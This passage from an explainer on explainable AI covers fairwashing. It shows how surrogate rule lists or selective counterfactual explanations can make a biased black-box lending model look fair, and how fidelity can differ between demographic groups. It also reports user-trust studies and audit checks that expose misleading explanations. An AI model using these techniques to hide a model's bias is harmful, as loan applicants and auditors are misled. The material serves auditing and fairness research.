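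Explaining one decision at a time makes fairwashing much easier, because the surrogate has to match the black box for only one person. The researchers took 2,634 women for whom the forest had predicted a low income and whose neighbourhoods in the data showed some unfairness. With a high enough *β*, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the same prediction as the forest and had zero unfairness among similar people.

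A bank may be able to mislead applicants without using a surrogate model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, and not mention that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. Both statements may be true of the black box, so checking the one she received wouldn't reveal the bank's bias.

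In the 2019 experiments, the rule lists were slightly less faithful on people outside the group they were made for, which might have helped an auditor spot them. This looks less promising since Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that a fairwashed surrogate can also justify a black box's later decisions, and that the attack can transfer to other black boxes. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all surrogates with high fidelity. If the bank could produce one surrogate with no difference in refusal rates and another with a difference of 20 percentage points, both at 98% fidelity, neither would be good evidence about the black box.

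### Fidelity that differs between groups

A surrogate can make a black box look fair without anyone intending it. The earlier surrogate clears all 60 applicants whom the bank falsely flagged. Suppose 28 of them belong to the minority and 32 to the majority.

| | Majority (800) | Minority (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the black box | 160 (20%) | 60 (30%) | 220 |
| Refused by the surrogate | 128 (16%) | 32 (16%) | 160 |
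| Fidelity | 96% | 86% | 94% |

The black-box model wrongly refuses 14% of the minority group and 4% of the majority group. The surrogate model used to explain it reproduces every decision except these wrongful refusals, so the explanation does not show the difference between the groups. The surrogate's average fidelity of 94% does not reveal the omission.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the identity behind this example:

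$$\text{gap}(g)-\text{gap}(f)=\bar d_{\text{minority}}-\bar d_{\text{majority}}$$

Here the gap is the minority's refusal rate minus the majority's, and *d̄* is the average of *g* − *f* in a group, where a refusal counts as 1. In the example, the right-hand side is −14 − (−4) = −10 points, which cancels the black box's 10-point gap.

They then measured fidelity by group on four data sets, with neural networks and logistic regressions as black boxes. The table shows some results for the neural networks, in percentage points. The last column is for a small decision tree fitted to the whole network, and the others are for LIME.

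| Data and groups | LIME: worst group below average | LIME: average gap between groups | LIME: the same gap in AUC | Tree: worst group below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Bar exam, by race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| Deaths in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Repeat offending, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The first two columns use label agreement. The AUC here treats the black box's predictions as the true classes.

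Average fidelity was above 85% for every LIME explanation, but someone who saw only that figure would have badly overestimated how faithful the explanations were for one racial group in the bar exam data. On the last two data sets, the fidelity gaps between groups are small enough that many users could ignore them.

The majority can also be the group with worse explanations. Judging from the first two figures, that group made up about two-thirds of the people in the income data, so it was the men. Part of this gap is probably the baseline effect described earlier, since the network may predict a low income for nearly all women. The much smaller gap in AUC supports this reading.

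Shortening explanations can also reduce their fidelity more for some groups than for others. SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups when it used every feature, because it then matched the black box exactly. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

The researchers tried three remedies, with mixed results:

- They refitted LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong. With neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets, but gaps of one or two points remained in places.
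- They balanced the groups in the decision tree's training data. This didn't help on most data sets, and it widened the gap for one of the intensive-care models.
- They trained fairer black boxes. On the bar exam data, the tree's average gap between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 in label agreement but rose from 5.8 to 7.0 in AUC.

Larger fidelity gaps may make decisions less accurate for some groups than for others, according to simulations of people using explanations to help them decide.

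### Whether users notice low fidelity

People could ignore unfaithful explanations if they could recognize them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested how fidelity and accuracy affect trust, using 286 valid responses from 327 people recruited online.

Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. The researchers made the worst one by reversing the labels in its training data. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words, either the most decisive words or random ones. To check fidelity, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original prediction at least 97% of the time with the decisive words and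 72% to 77% of the time with the random words.

The researchers measured trust by giving participants a questionnaire and by counting how often they changed a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. The last column gives these changes as a share of the cases where the participant was right at first and the classifier was wrong.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Followed the classifier into a mistake |
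|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Decisive | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Decisive | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Decisive | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Papenmeier and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy affected self-reported trust more than its explanations did. With the best classifier, participants reported the same trust whether the highlighted words were decisive or random, so they may not have noticed the low fidelity. Random words did lower trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate. The researchers suggest that its frequent mistakes made people more attentive. If so, people are most likely to miss a bad explanation when the classifier is usually right.

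A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can make the prediction more convincing, which is worrying for anyone who treats fidelity as a safeguard. With the best classifier, participants who saw faithful explanations made a mistake by following it six times as often as those who saw none. But each participant had at most about one chance to make such a mistake, and each condition had only about 32 people. The researchers themselves call this measure ambiguous and highly variable.

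They also conclude that high-fidelity explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This is consistent with the bail study because participants in the tweet study could compare each prediction with their own judgement of a tweet, and the worst classifier was nearly always wrong. The law students in the bail study saw only rules and had no predictions to check. A refused loan applicant is more like the law students, because she can't see how often the bank's black box is right.

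Other studies support the view that users are poor judges of explanations. Carton, Mei and Resnick studied a similar task and reached the conclusion in their title, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants spent little time on the explanations, which surprised the researchers.

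In a study of 364 people, Šabanović and Kapadia (2025) found that trust depends on when errors occur and how serious they are, not just on accuracy. People could therefore trust one black box more than another for reasons unrelated to their explanations, even if both are 90% accurate.

### Checks that can expose a misleading explanation

Since users may not notice a problem, the bank or its auditor has to look for it. Reporting fidelity by group would reveal the problem with the surrogate whose fidelity is 96% for the majority and 86% for the minority. The margin of error for 200 people is about five points, but the bank can reduce it by running both models on more minority applicants. The bank should also report fidelity for separate regions of the data, such as applicants close to the threshold for refusal.

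Measuring fidelity by group isn't enough. Suppose a surrogate approves ten of the 60 refused minority applicants and refuses 40 more of the majority. It then refuses 25% of each group and has 95% fidelity for both, so the ten-point gap in the original model's refusal rates disappears even though fidelity is equal. The auditor should also compare the two models' refusal rates within each group to see the direction of the disagreements.

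Coverage should also be broken down by group. If the bank withholds an explanation whenever the surrogate disagrees with the black box, the surrogate that clears all 60 false flags leaves 28 of the 60 refused minority applicants (47%) without a reason, compared with 32 of the 160 other refused applicants (20%). All the applicants left without a reason would have repaid their loans.

None of these figures reveals a stand-in feature, because the surrogate's outputs match the black box's. To find one, the auditor needs cases where the stand-in and the feature it replaces vary independently. She could change the ethnicity in an applicant's record, leave the postcode the same and query the black box again. If its decisions change, a surrogate that doesn't use ethnicity is misleading. Some altered records may be unlike any real applicant, so a few odd results would prove little, but a consistent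 pattern would be hard to attribute to unrealistic records.

Letting people ask their own questions may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining law students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model's real rules.

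*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 160 online workers in which some styles of explanation made people more confident that a model was fair. A company that chooses the style can therefore influence whether people judge a model fair, even if every explanation is accurate. Different styles also seemed better suited to exposing different problems, such as unfairness throughout a model or unequal treatment in a particular case, so using several styles may expose more than using one.

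Replacing the black box, as Rudin recommends, wouldn't settle whether the model is fair, because a readable tree can also use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. The auditor would at least see the postcodes in the tree, but changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity wouldn't change its decisions. She would have to judge whether postcodes predict default for some other reason. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that establishing the fairness of explanations from observed data also requires assumptions about what causes what.
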